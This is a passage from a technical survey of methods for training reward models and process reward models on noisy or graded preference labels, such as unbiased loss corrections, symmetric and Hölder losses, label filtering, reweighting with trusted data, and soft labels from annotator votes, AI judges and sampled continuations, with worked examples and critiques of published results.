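$$\hat\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

This correction subtracts a multiple of the gap from the loss, whereas label smoothing adds a multiple of it. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is equivalent to cross-entropy with targets of $4/3$ and $-1/3$ in place of 1 and 0. The average target for the example pair is $0.74 \times \frac43 - 0.26 \times \frac13 = 0.9$, so the best gap is again 2.20.

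The correction increases variance. It puts the two targets $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ apart rather than 1, which multiplies the random error from a finite number of labels by the same factor, 1.67 in the example. A hundred clean labels would estimate the 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03. A hundred noisy labels with the correction give a standard error of 0.073, so matching the clean estimate takes about six times as many labels.

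The corrected loss also has a drawback when the network can fit each label separately, because the loss for a single record, $\ell(\Delta) - \Delta/3$, has no lower limit. At a gap of 4, the push towards the recorded winner is 0.02 under the plain loss and 0.35 under the corrected one, and the corrected push never falls below one third however large the gap becomes. The corrected loss is unbiased for a fixed model, but a network that memorises its training set fits the particular flips in that set. A developer who uses the correction should train briefly or limit the size of the scores.

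The same correction works for other losses. For squared error on the gap, it raises the target from 1 to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$, and the loss still has a finite minimum.

### Guarantees and tests

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the unbiased loss to preference learning, mainly for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy, using a multiple of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ as the score of a response. The algebra above holds whether the score comes from a reward model or a policy. Experimental results transfer less reliably between the two, because they are different networks used for different purposes.

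Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, comes with a bound. With $n$ comparisons and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ parameters, up to normalization, the shortfall in true reward relative to the best policy is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes roughly $\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$ times as many comparisons as with clean labels: 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. The sixfold increase in the example is higher because flips also make the labels on a lopsided pair more variable, an effect the bound includes in its constants. The bound assumes that the flip rate is known and that the starting policy's responses cover the relevant features well. For neural networks in general, the bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not shrink with more data.

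Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the correction on a separate reward model. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped each label in a set of 10,000 pairs with a probability of 40%. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy's average true reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. With DPO, smoothing did worse than the plain loss, at 0.83 against 0.88, while rDPO reached 0.99. The task was easy, and the researchers had removed pairs whose true rewards were nearly equal, so every flip was a clear error.

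The true flip rate is unknown in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dialogue data. The researchers tried rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, DPO improved the win rate over the starting policy by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. The 10% is not an estimate of the flip rate, because random flips leave the correct order unchanged and accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many there are. The search mostly set how strongly training widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

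### What a wrong flip rate does

Suppose the developer assumes a rate $\varepsilon'$ when the true one is $\varepsilon$. The unbiased loss then aims at a probability of

$$\frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the observed frequency. For the example pair, with $\tilde p = 0.74$ and a true flip rate of 0.2:

| Assumed flip rate | Probability the loss aims at | Best gap |
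|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | none finite |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, while assuming too high a rate inflates the gap. Once the assumed rate exceeds 0.26, the share of records that favour the worse response, no finite gap is large enough to fit the records. This limit is lower for clearer preferences. A true 99% preference appears as 79.4% in the records, so an assumed rate of 0.21 is too high. Developers who are unsure of the rate should choose a value at the low end of the plausible range.

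### Losses that do not need the flip rate

For one class of losses the correction is unnecessary. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta) = K$ for some constant $K$. Averaging such a loss over random flips gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(K - \ell(\Delta)) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon K.$$

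At any flip rate below one half, the noisy loss is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. The reward model with the lower clean loss therefore also has the lower noisy loss, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

The sigmoid loss, $\ell(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta)$, is symmetric, unlike the logistic loss. It equals the probability the model gives to the opposite of the label, so the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1. The ramp loss is also symmetric. It falls linearly from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1 and is flat elsewhere.

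The price is the size of the gaps. On a pair whose recorded frequency is $\tilde p$, the average sigmoid loss is

$$\tilde p\,\sigma(-\Delta) + (1-\tilde p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \tilde p - (2\tilde p - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

Whenever $\tilde p$ is above one half, this expected loss keeps falling as the gap grows. For the example pair, it falls from 0.50 at a gap of 0 towards 0.26 without reaching a minimum. The best gap is therefore infinite, even for a pair with a 51% preference. Minimizing the loss recovers the order of the responses despite the noise, but it doesn't recover the preference probabilities, even from clean labels. Under the ramp loss, every gap of 1 or more is equally good, so the gap doesn't show the strength of preference either.

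Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the best policy under a KL penalty gets more true reward than the starting policy. The theorem does not establish how much more. A reward model that exaggerates the gaps between responses can meet the ranking condition and still concentrate the policy on a few responses that are only slightly better than the rest.

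Their test of separate reward models used pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward, and 10,000 training pairs. These are the accuracies at picking the larger digit:

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The differences are large, but the networks made 100 passes over the data, so those trained with the logistic loss had ample time to fit the flipped labels. The benefit will probably be smaller for language-model developers who stop after one pass.

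Nishimori and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs, using DPO with each loss. On UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences labelled by GPT-4, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7% at a flip rate of 40%, against 55.5% for the logistic loss. It also led by 3.0 points with no added flips, so more than half of that 5.2-point advantage may have nothing to do with the artificial noise. (UltraFeedback has errors of its own, which could account for some of the lead on the original labels.)

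In the same test, rDPO did no better than plain DPO, at 55.2%, although the researchers gave it the true flip rate. One possible reason is that DPO gaps stay small in a short run. Near a gap of zero, the unbiased loss gives every record almost the same weight, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. A sign error may be a simpler explanation. The paper's appendix prints the rDPO loss with the wrong sign on its second term, so it adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which turns rDPO into rescaled label smoothing. If the code contains the same error, the comparison did not test rDPO.

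### When flips favour one side

The flip rate may depend on which response was truly better. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the rate when the first-listed response is better, $\varepsilon_n$ the rate when the second is better, and $\pi_p$ the share of pairs in which the first is better. A lemma by Nishimori and colleagues reduces this asymmetric noise to symmetric noise with a single rate,

$$\bar\varepsilon = \pi_p\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

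The argument works because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses both the label and the sign of the gap, which leaves the loss unchanged. One can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the pairs, so that neither position has an advantage and the two flip rates are replaced by their weighted average. In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators never flip the labels on those pairs, and they flip half of the others, so the equivalent rate is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$.

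This handles position bias, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first, as long as the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. But the lemma can fail in the case Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate it, where annotators favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is always listed first and deserves to win 40% of the time. If annotators never flip its wins but flip 40% of its losses, it wins $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 64\%$ of the records. The labels now rank GPT-4 above GPT-3, which reverses the true order, and neither a symmetric loss nor the unbiased loss with the overall flip rate of 24% can restore it. Swapping positions at random does not help, because annotators favour GPT-4's answer wherever it is listed.

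### A flip rate for each pair

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, so the flip rate may also vary with the content. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Their loss differs from the unbiased one in form. They leave the label alone and add the noise to the model's prediction:

$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big], \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta).$$

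With $\varepsilon_x = 0.2$, the bracket matches the observed 0.74 when $p = 0.9$, so this loss also restores the gap of 2.20. It behaves better on outliers. At a flip rate of 0.2, a single label can cost at most $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, and the gradient is the plain one multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}.$$

At a gap of −4, the push towards the recorded winner is 0.05, compared with 0.98 under the plain loss and 1.32 under the unbiased loss. The gradient is zero at $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ and changes sign above that, which amounts to reversing the label.

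A logistic regression, the flip model, computes $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their scores. The inputs are averages and absolute differences of these quantities, so swapping the two responses doesn't change them. The flip model can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, or on responses of very different lengths, but it cannot represent a preference for the longer response. Training starts with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

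A more basic difficulty is telling noise from weak preference. A recorded frequency of 74% fits both a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips and a true preference of 0.74 with none. The loss can separate the two only because the flip model is simple and uses just a few features. The difficulty also appears in the theory, where one theorem assumes an accurate flip model to prove that the policy converges to the right answer, and another assumes an accurate policy to prove that the flip model converges.

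Xu and colleagues tested the loss with DPO. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and 40% of the labels flipped, it correctly predicted 70.8% of clean test preferences, while the best of five rivals reached 54.1%. rDPO fell to 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loss reached 78.9% and the best rival 66.6%. The test favoured the method because the researchers created the noise with a random logistic model over the same family of features, flipping every pair to which it gave a probability above 0.8. The wrong labels therefore filled a definite region of the feature space, and a logistic model using length alone could identify much of that region. This also explains why a uniform correction failed, since no single rate suits data in which some pairs are always flipped and the rest never are. With no added flips, the method led the next best by 2.3 points in accuracy and trailed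 slightly in win rate.

### Discounting labels the model finds implausible

An alternative is to let the model's own confidence decide how much a label counts. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, build a DPO loss from the Hölder divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions that is less sensitive to outliers than the KL divergence. For a record to which the model gives a probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, the loss is

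$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma},$$

and the size of its gradient is $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2$. As the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, $p$ goes to 0 and so does the label's influence. Statisticians call this property redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that plain DPO, label smoothing and rDPO all lack it.

At $\gamma = 1$, this loss equals $(1-p)^2 - 1$, which is squared error on the probability minus a constant. At $\gamma = 2$, the default used in the main experiments, it equals $2p^3 - 3p^2$. This version is symmetric because its values at $p$ and $1-p$ always sum to −1. Like other symmetric losses, it tolerates random flips at an unknown rate, and its best gap is infinite.

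The table compares how strongly each loss pushes towards the recorded winner at three gaps, with the flip rate and the smoothing strength both set to 0.2. It also gives each loss's best gap for the example pair.

| Loss | Gap −4 | Gap 0 | Gap 4 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 2.20 |
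| Noise added to the prediction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 2.20 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | none finite |
| Hölder, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.002 | none finite |

The losses in the last three rows give very little weight to labels that contradict a confident model. Like squared error on the probability, they suit a model that is already mostly right.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. Roughly, if the model gives a probability near 1 to 80% of the records and near 0 to the rest, the estimate is 20%. On the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate rose from 24% at $\gamma = 2$ to 41% at $\gamma = 6$, while the share of flagged labels that were actually flipped fell from 93% to 83%. The developer no longer has to supply a flip rate but has to choose $\gamma$, which affects the estimate.

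On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, the Hölder loss had a win rate of 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. The method estimated that about 25% of the original HH labels were wrong. Removing the flagged records improved results with every loss tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat the Hölder loss on the full data. This is a practical reason to use a robust loss to find suspicious labels and a simpler one for the final training.

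Filtering, however, tends to overstate preferences on which people are divided. A filter can detect only that a record contradicts the model, and in the example pair 8 of the 26 contradictory records reflect genuine preferences. If the filter removes 20 of them, matching the true flip rate, the better response wins 74 of the remaining 80 and the best gap rises to 2.51. If it removes all 26, all the remaining records favor the better response.

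### Leaving records unmatched

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, judge a label by its neighbours as well. Their method, SelectiveRM, is for separate reward models that predict a rating for each response, so the pairwise example does not apply directly. It takes a frozen embedding $z_i$ of each prompt and response and computes a cost for matching recorded rating $r_i$ with the model's prediction $\hat r_j$ for another response:

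$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j).$$

Optimal transport is the problem of finding the complete matching between two sets of points that has the smallest total mismatch. SelectiveRM uses a partial matching that covers only a share $\kappa$ of the records. A rating that differs from the predictions for similar responses has no close match, so the solver leaves it out, and training minimises the total mismatch over the remaining pairs.

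The developer has to choose $\kappa$, which should be close to the share of correct ratings, and assume that distance in the embedding space reflects similarity in quality. On a synthetic example, the matching excluded all the wrong ratings at $\kappa = 0.6$. Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the clean loss and report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The bound covers only the records that the method keeps, and the records it drops could include most of the unusual prompts in a dataset.

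Their estimates of noise in public datasets show how hard it is to set $\kappa$. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH and 47.8% of SHP, another human-labelled collection. For HH, Fujisawa and colleagues estimated 25%, and a setting of 10% worked best for Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. A label can also get a low probability because the judgement is a matter of taste or the classifier is weak, so these percentages are poor estimates of the flip rate. Using 39% in the unbiased loss would overcorrect badly if the true rate were nearer to 10%.

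### Reweighting the data with a trusted set

All the methods so far use only the noisy labels, so they cannot detect an error that many labels share, such as a bias towards long answers. Even partial matching keeps these labels, because they agree with their neighbours. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the dataset.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide how much each training record should count. They multiply each record's Bradley–Terry loss by a weight $w_i \ge 0$. To find the weights, they train a reward model, measure its loss on the trusted set, and differentiate that loss with respect to each weight by working back through the training steps. They then lower the weights of records that increased that loss and train again. Splitting a training run into 10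 or 20 segments, with an update after each, makes this computationally feasible. The method can also learn a formula that computes weights from an embedding, instead of learning a separate weight for each record. The formula can then be applied to new data and larger models.

The main experiment trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons from users of a public chatbot arena. The trusted set held 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answers. On a separate test set of the same kind, the weighted model had a log loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that selects a subset of the data. The weighted model's loss was 15% lower than with unweighted training, which implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time.

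So this small model learned very little about technical answers from the arena data as a whole, which left the weights plenty of room to improve it. The result does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding wrong labels, because arena users may have labelled correctly by their own standards but judged other things. Driss and colleagues see an advantage in handling spam, irrelevant topics and poor synthetic labels with one procedure.

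Weights cannot do everything a corrected loss can. If they depend on the prompt and the two responses but not on which response won, the example pair still shows a 74% preference, and the reward gap that minimizes its loss is still 1.05. The weights only change how much that pair matters relative to others. Weights that depend on the winner can shift the 74% in either direction, but fitting thousands of them to a small trusted set can overfit that set.

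A cheaper use of a trusted set is to measure the flip rate. If the trusted and original labels differ on 20% of 500 pairs, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. The lower end of that range, 16.5%, is a safe value to use in the unbiased loss. This method works only if the trusted label records the true majority preference. If it records one more person's vote, the developer will count ordinary disagreements as flips, and two honest annotators will disagree 18% of the time on a pair where people prefer one response 90 to 10.

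## Training on graded labels from votes, judges and sampled continuations

When 90% of people prefer one response to another, a single vote gives a label of 1 or 0, but a soft label of 0.9 records the split. A developer who can get several judgements of a pair, or one judgement with a probability attached, can put the disagreement into the label instead of correcting for it in the loss. How well this works depends on where the probability comes from.

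### Four sources of soft labels

With annotator votes, the label is the share of annotators who chose the first response. Training on that share, weighted by the number of votes, gives the same gradient as training on each vote separately, so the soft label improves on the majority vote but not on the individual votes. The share is also imprecise when there are few votes. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the share among four annotators has a standard error of 0.23. A unanimous vote gives a hard label, for which the loss-minimizing reward gap is infinite. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which changes the label for three votes out of three from 1 to 4/5.

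An AI judge is a language model that compares the two responses. The developer asks it to answer A or B, reads the probabilities it assigns to those two tokens, and divides the probability of A by their sum. The order of the responses can affect the result, so it helps to ask again with the responses swapped. Suppose the judge gives one response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. If position adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the two log-odds (2.20 and 0.41) cancels that constant and gives a label of 0.79. If the judge's provider does not reveal token probabilities, the developer can sample several verdicts or ask for numerical scores.

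Several reward models can also vote on a pair. The label is then the average of their predicted probabilities, or the share of models that score the first response higher.

Process reward models need a label for every step of a solution, and human step labels are expensive. Monte Carlo estimation instead uses a language model, the solver, to continue the solution several times from the step in question. The label is the share of continuations that reach the known correct answer. If three of eight succeed, the label is 0.375. A common hard-label version marks the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Because these labels describe single steps, the reward model's prediction $p$ is a score for the step and no longer comes from a reward gap.

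### What the model learns from a soft label

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, for both soft and hard labels. Random errors in soft labels therefore average out over many similar examples, but the model learns a constant error in full. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the longer response. Two equally good responses of different lengths then get a label of 0.69, which looks suitably cautious but should be 0.5. The loss is lowest when the model gives the longer response a reward 0.8 higher than the shorter one.

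A student model can even end up more biased than its judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on preferences from two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B. On test pairs designed to expose length bias, the two teachers picked the right response 44% and 47% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' choices with the Bradley–Terry loss managed 6% and 12%. (The percentages suggest that this category has only 34 pairs.)

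Geometric averaging, a technique from DPO, uses the soft label $q$ differently. It replaces the likelihood of each response with a weighted geometric mean of the two responses' likelihoods, with weights $q$ and $1-q$. The gap between the two logarithms shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$, and the loss becomes

$$L=-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\Delta\big).$$

At a gap of zero, the geometric loss and cross-entropy have gradients of the same size, $q-\tfrac12$, but the gradients diverge as the gap grows. With a label of 0.6, cross-entropy is minimized at a gap of 0.41 and pushes larger gaps back down, with a gradient of size 0.38 at a gap of 4. At that gap, the geometric loss still pushes the gap up, with a gradient of size 0.06. It treats the soft label as a weight rather than a target, so it can preserve the ranking but does not recover the preference probability. A pair labelled 0.5 contributes no gradient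 to the geometric loss, whereas cross-entropy pushes the pair's two scores toward equality.

### Ten reward models as voters

In an early large test of model voting, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, January 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH dialogues, each with the data in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the reward gap between the recorded winner and loser, averaged across the ten models. For about 25% of the training pairs it was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the recorded loser higher, even though they had been trained on those labels.

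The researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted the pairs by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

The researchers then sorted the training data in the same way, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models with about 50% accuracy. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made that data useful. The strongest tenth was not the best training set. Its training loss fell quickly to zero, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns, and smoothing the labels helped.

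The experiments on the full dataset compared label flipping, label smoothing and a margin loss that used preference strength as the margin. The method called "soft label" applies ordinary smoothing to every pair with negative strength, so it does not give each pair its own probability. The plain model and the model with only a margin scored best on the original validation labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps, but fluctuated on the labels from GPT-4. The models with flipped or smoothed labels were steadier. When policies were trained without a KL penalty, those using the first two reward models moved away from their starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, while the others did so steadily. In GPT-4's evaluations, all the methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpfulness.

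This is good evidence that the votes identify suspicious labels, but a weak basis for a probability. The ten models differ only in the randomness of training, so their spread does not measure how divided people are. They can also all share a bias in the data. Like the estimate by Fujisawa and colleagues, the 25% includes genuine minority preferences as well. A developer can use preference strength to choose which pairs to annotate again, which is safer than reversing their labels automatically.

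### Regressing to a teacher's margins

A judge that scores each response provides more than a winner. Zhou and colleagues asked their teachers for scores from 1 to 10 and trained the student's reward gap to match the difference:

$$L=(\Delta-m)^2,\qquad m=s_T(y_c)-s_T(y_r),$$

where $s_T$ is the teacher's score. They also tested other uses of the same scores, including cross-entropy with a soft label of $\sigma(m)$. For a single pair, that loss and the squared error have the same best gap, $m$.

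Squared error and cross-entropy differ in how strongly they push the student's gap towards the teacher's margin. If the margin is 6 and the gap is 3, squared error gives a gradient of magnitude 6, while cross-entropy gives 0.045, because gaps of 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998. Squared error therefore trains the student to distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one. As with other regression targets, it also gives the teacher's large mistakes a large influence.

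The students had 10,000 instructions and no human preference labels. These are their average scores on RewardBench:

| Training target | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only, Bradley–Terry | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with the teacher's margin | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Cross-entropy on $\sigma(m)$ | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Regression on each response's score | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Squared error on the margin | 72.7 | 75.7 |

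Every method that used the scores did at least slightly better than training on the winner alone. Margin regression led with one teacher and regression on the separate scores led with the other, so the table is not enough to conclude that margins are the better target. The order also depends on the data. In a second experiment, which used existing preference labels and kept only pairs where the teacher agreed with them, Bradley–Terry with a margin reached 78.6 and 79.9, ahead of soft labels (77.0 and 79.3) and regression on separate scores (75.2 and 78.4).

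The complete RM-Distiller method scored 79.5 and 80.2 without human labels, and most of that gain came from other components. The teacher edits a rejected response as little as needed to make it good, so the two versions differ mainly in quality. The student also keeps training on the teacher's text, which is meant to preserve its knowledge of language. When the teacher scores an edited response, it is given the original's score and its own critique. This raised the average with Qwen3-14B from 75.8 to 78.7 compared with scoring both responses without that context. The context also indicates which response is supposed to be better, so some of the margin between the two scores may reflect that hint.

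Using $\sigma(m)$ as a label treats the judge's score margin $m$ as log-odds, so that a 3-point lead means a 95% preference, but nothing in the scoring prompt puts the points on that scale. With some human comparisons, a developer can fit a factor $k$ so that $\sigma(km)$ matches how often people agree with the judge. Squared error on the raw margin avoids the conversion, but the reward is then in the judge's units and the developer has to retune the KL penalty.

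### How much eight continuations can show

If the solver's true success rate from a step is $s$, the step's label, which is the share of successes in $n$ continuations, has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. With $s=0.5$ and eight continuations, the standard error is 0.18, and 29% of labels will be off by 0.25 or more. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at the same success rate takes 100 continuations per step.

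The hard label uses the same eight continuations but has a different average, $1-(1-s)^8$. The table compares the two labels, and the standard deviation shows how much each varies between repeated samples.

| True success rate | Soft label: average | Soft label: standard deviation | Hard label: average | Hard label: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
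| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The hard label is almost always 1 when the solver succeeds at least 30% of the time, and it is very noisy when success is rare. Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more precise, but it changes the meaning of the hard label by making it more lenient. If the solver recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step gets a hard label of 1 in 34% of cases with eight continuations and in 96% with 64.

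Neither label can distinguish a correct step in a hard problem from a wrong step in an easy one if the solver reaches the right answer equally often from both.

### Hard and soft labels for solution steps

The main evidence for hard labels comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team evaluated process reward models on Best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Best-of-8 measures how often the solution the model scores highest out of eight has the right final answer. ProcessBench tests whether the model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

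In the first runs, with eight continuations for each step, hard and soft labels performed similarly. Hard labels scored 65.5 on best-of-8 and soft labels 64.4, and both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The team then used a 72-billion-parameter language model as a judge to check every step in 3 million labelled examples. They kept only the 1.5 million examples in which the judge and the continuations placed the first error at the same step. On the filtered data, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones on both tests, although the paper shows the size of the difference only in charts.

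Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise hid the difference before filtering. They give two reasons for the weakness of soft labels. A step is either correct or not, so giving many correct steps labels well below 1 blurs the boundary between correct and incorrect steps. Eight continuations are also too few for an accurate estimate.

The filter may explain the gap better than the shortage of continuations, which cannot be the whole explanation because the hard labels come from the same eight samples and are noisier when success is rare. The position of the first error depends only on whether any continuation succeeded, so the judge in effect checks the hard label. A correct step with three successes out of eight passes the filter with a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. The judge has confirmed the hard label, but the error in the soft label remains. This would explain why the gap opened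 only after filtering, and it fits the team's point about blurred boundaries.

The choice of loss may also have contributed to the gap. In the first runs, the team trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with MSE. If the later comparison did the same, it changed both the loss and the label type. Both losses have the same best prediction for a given set of soft labels, so the loss alone is unlikely to explain a large gap, but ruling it out would require training on both label types with the same loss.

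### Success depends on the solver

The remaining explanation is that a continuation's success depends on the solver's ability as well as the step. If so, a model trained on such labels should reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from continuations and the other with labels from a judge. They trained a third model on human labels for other solutions. The table shows the percentage of fully correct ProcessBench solutions each model accepted, with problems ranging from school to olympiad level.

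| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 91.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| AI judge | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |
| Human annotators | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |

The explanation predicts the drop in the first row, but the drop does not occur in every model. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older collection of continuation labels, accepted at least 94% of correct solutions in every set but found only 7% and 4% of the errors in the two hardest sets.

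The best way to combine step scores depends on how the labels were made. For models trained on continuation labels, the last step's score selected better answers than the product or minimum of all the scores. For models trained on judge or human labels, the product or minimum selected better answers. Continuation labels train a model to forecast success, and a forecast at the last step already takes the earlier steps into account. Judge and human labels train it to assess each step separately, so the scores have to be combined.

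Using a stronger solver does not fix the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from eight continuations with human judgements of the same steps. With general-purpose Qwen2.5 solvers, the labels matched the human judgements 61.0% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 63.1% at 32 billion. A mathematical solver with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5%. A better solver fails less often after a correct step, but it also recovers more often from a wrong step, which can then be labelled correct.

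Their remedy uses a language model as a judge to check whether each successful continuation succeeded by explicitly correcting the step under evaluation. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With the 7-billion-parameter general solver, this raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% with a small judge and to 71.0% with a larger one. A process reward model trained on the corrected labels had an average F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. (The accuracies printed beside the 44.3 imply an F1 of about 47.) Both models used hard labels for the same 128,000 solutions, so the gain came from changing what the labels measure, not their form. Three further rounds, in which the model's own scores replaced labels that differed sharply from them, raised F1 to 57.4.

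### Methods that keep soft step labels

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) adjust the soft label for the solver's ability. They divide the step's success rate by an estimate of how often the solver answers the whole question correctly, and cap the result at 1. A step with a success rate of 0.3 gets a label of 0.75 if the solver answers the question correctly 40% of the time, and 0.33 if it does so 90% of the time. The adjustment separates some cases that a threshold on the success rate cannot.

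The study supports the adjustment with an analysis of 3,400 solutions checked by people. When the solver was weak on a question, its continuations tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct steps. A strong solver often placed the error too late, usually by only a few steps. The method therefore uses soft labels only from two steps before the first step with no successes, where the position of the error is most uncertain. Earlier steps get hard labels, as do all steps in solutions with no detected error. Using only hard labels or only soft labels gave worse results.

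A SCAN model trained on about 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter solver reached an F1 of 56.8, and adding data from two other solvers raised it to 59.1. A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. But the model trained on human labels accepted 87% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with only 45% and 48% for the two SCAN models, so the adjustment does not remove the effect of difficulty. The cap also biases labels slightly downward. If the solver succeeds half the time both from the start and from a correct step, the label should be 1, but with eight continuations it averages 0.86 because the cap corrects only overestimates.

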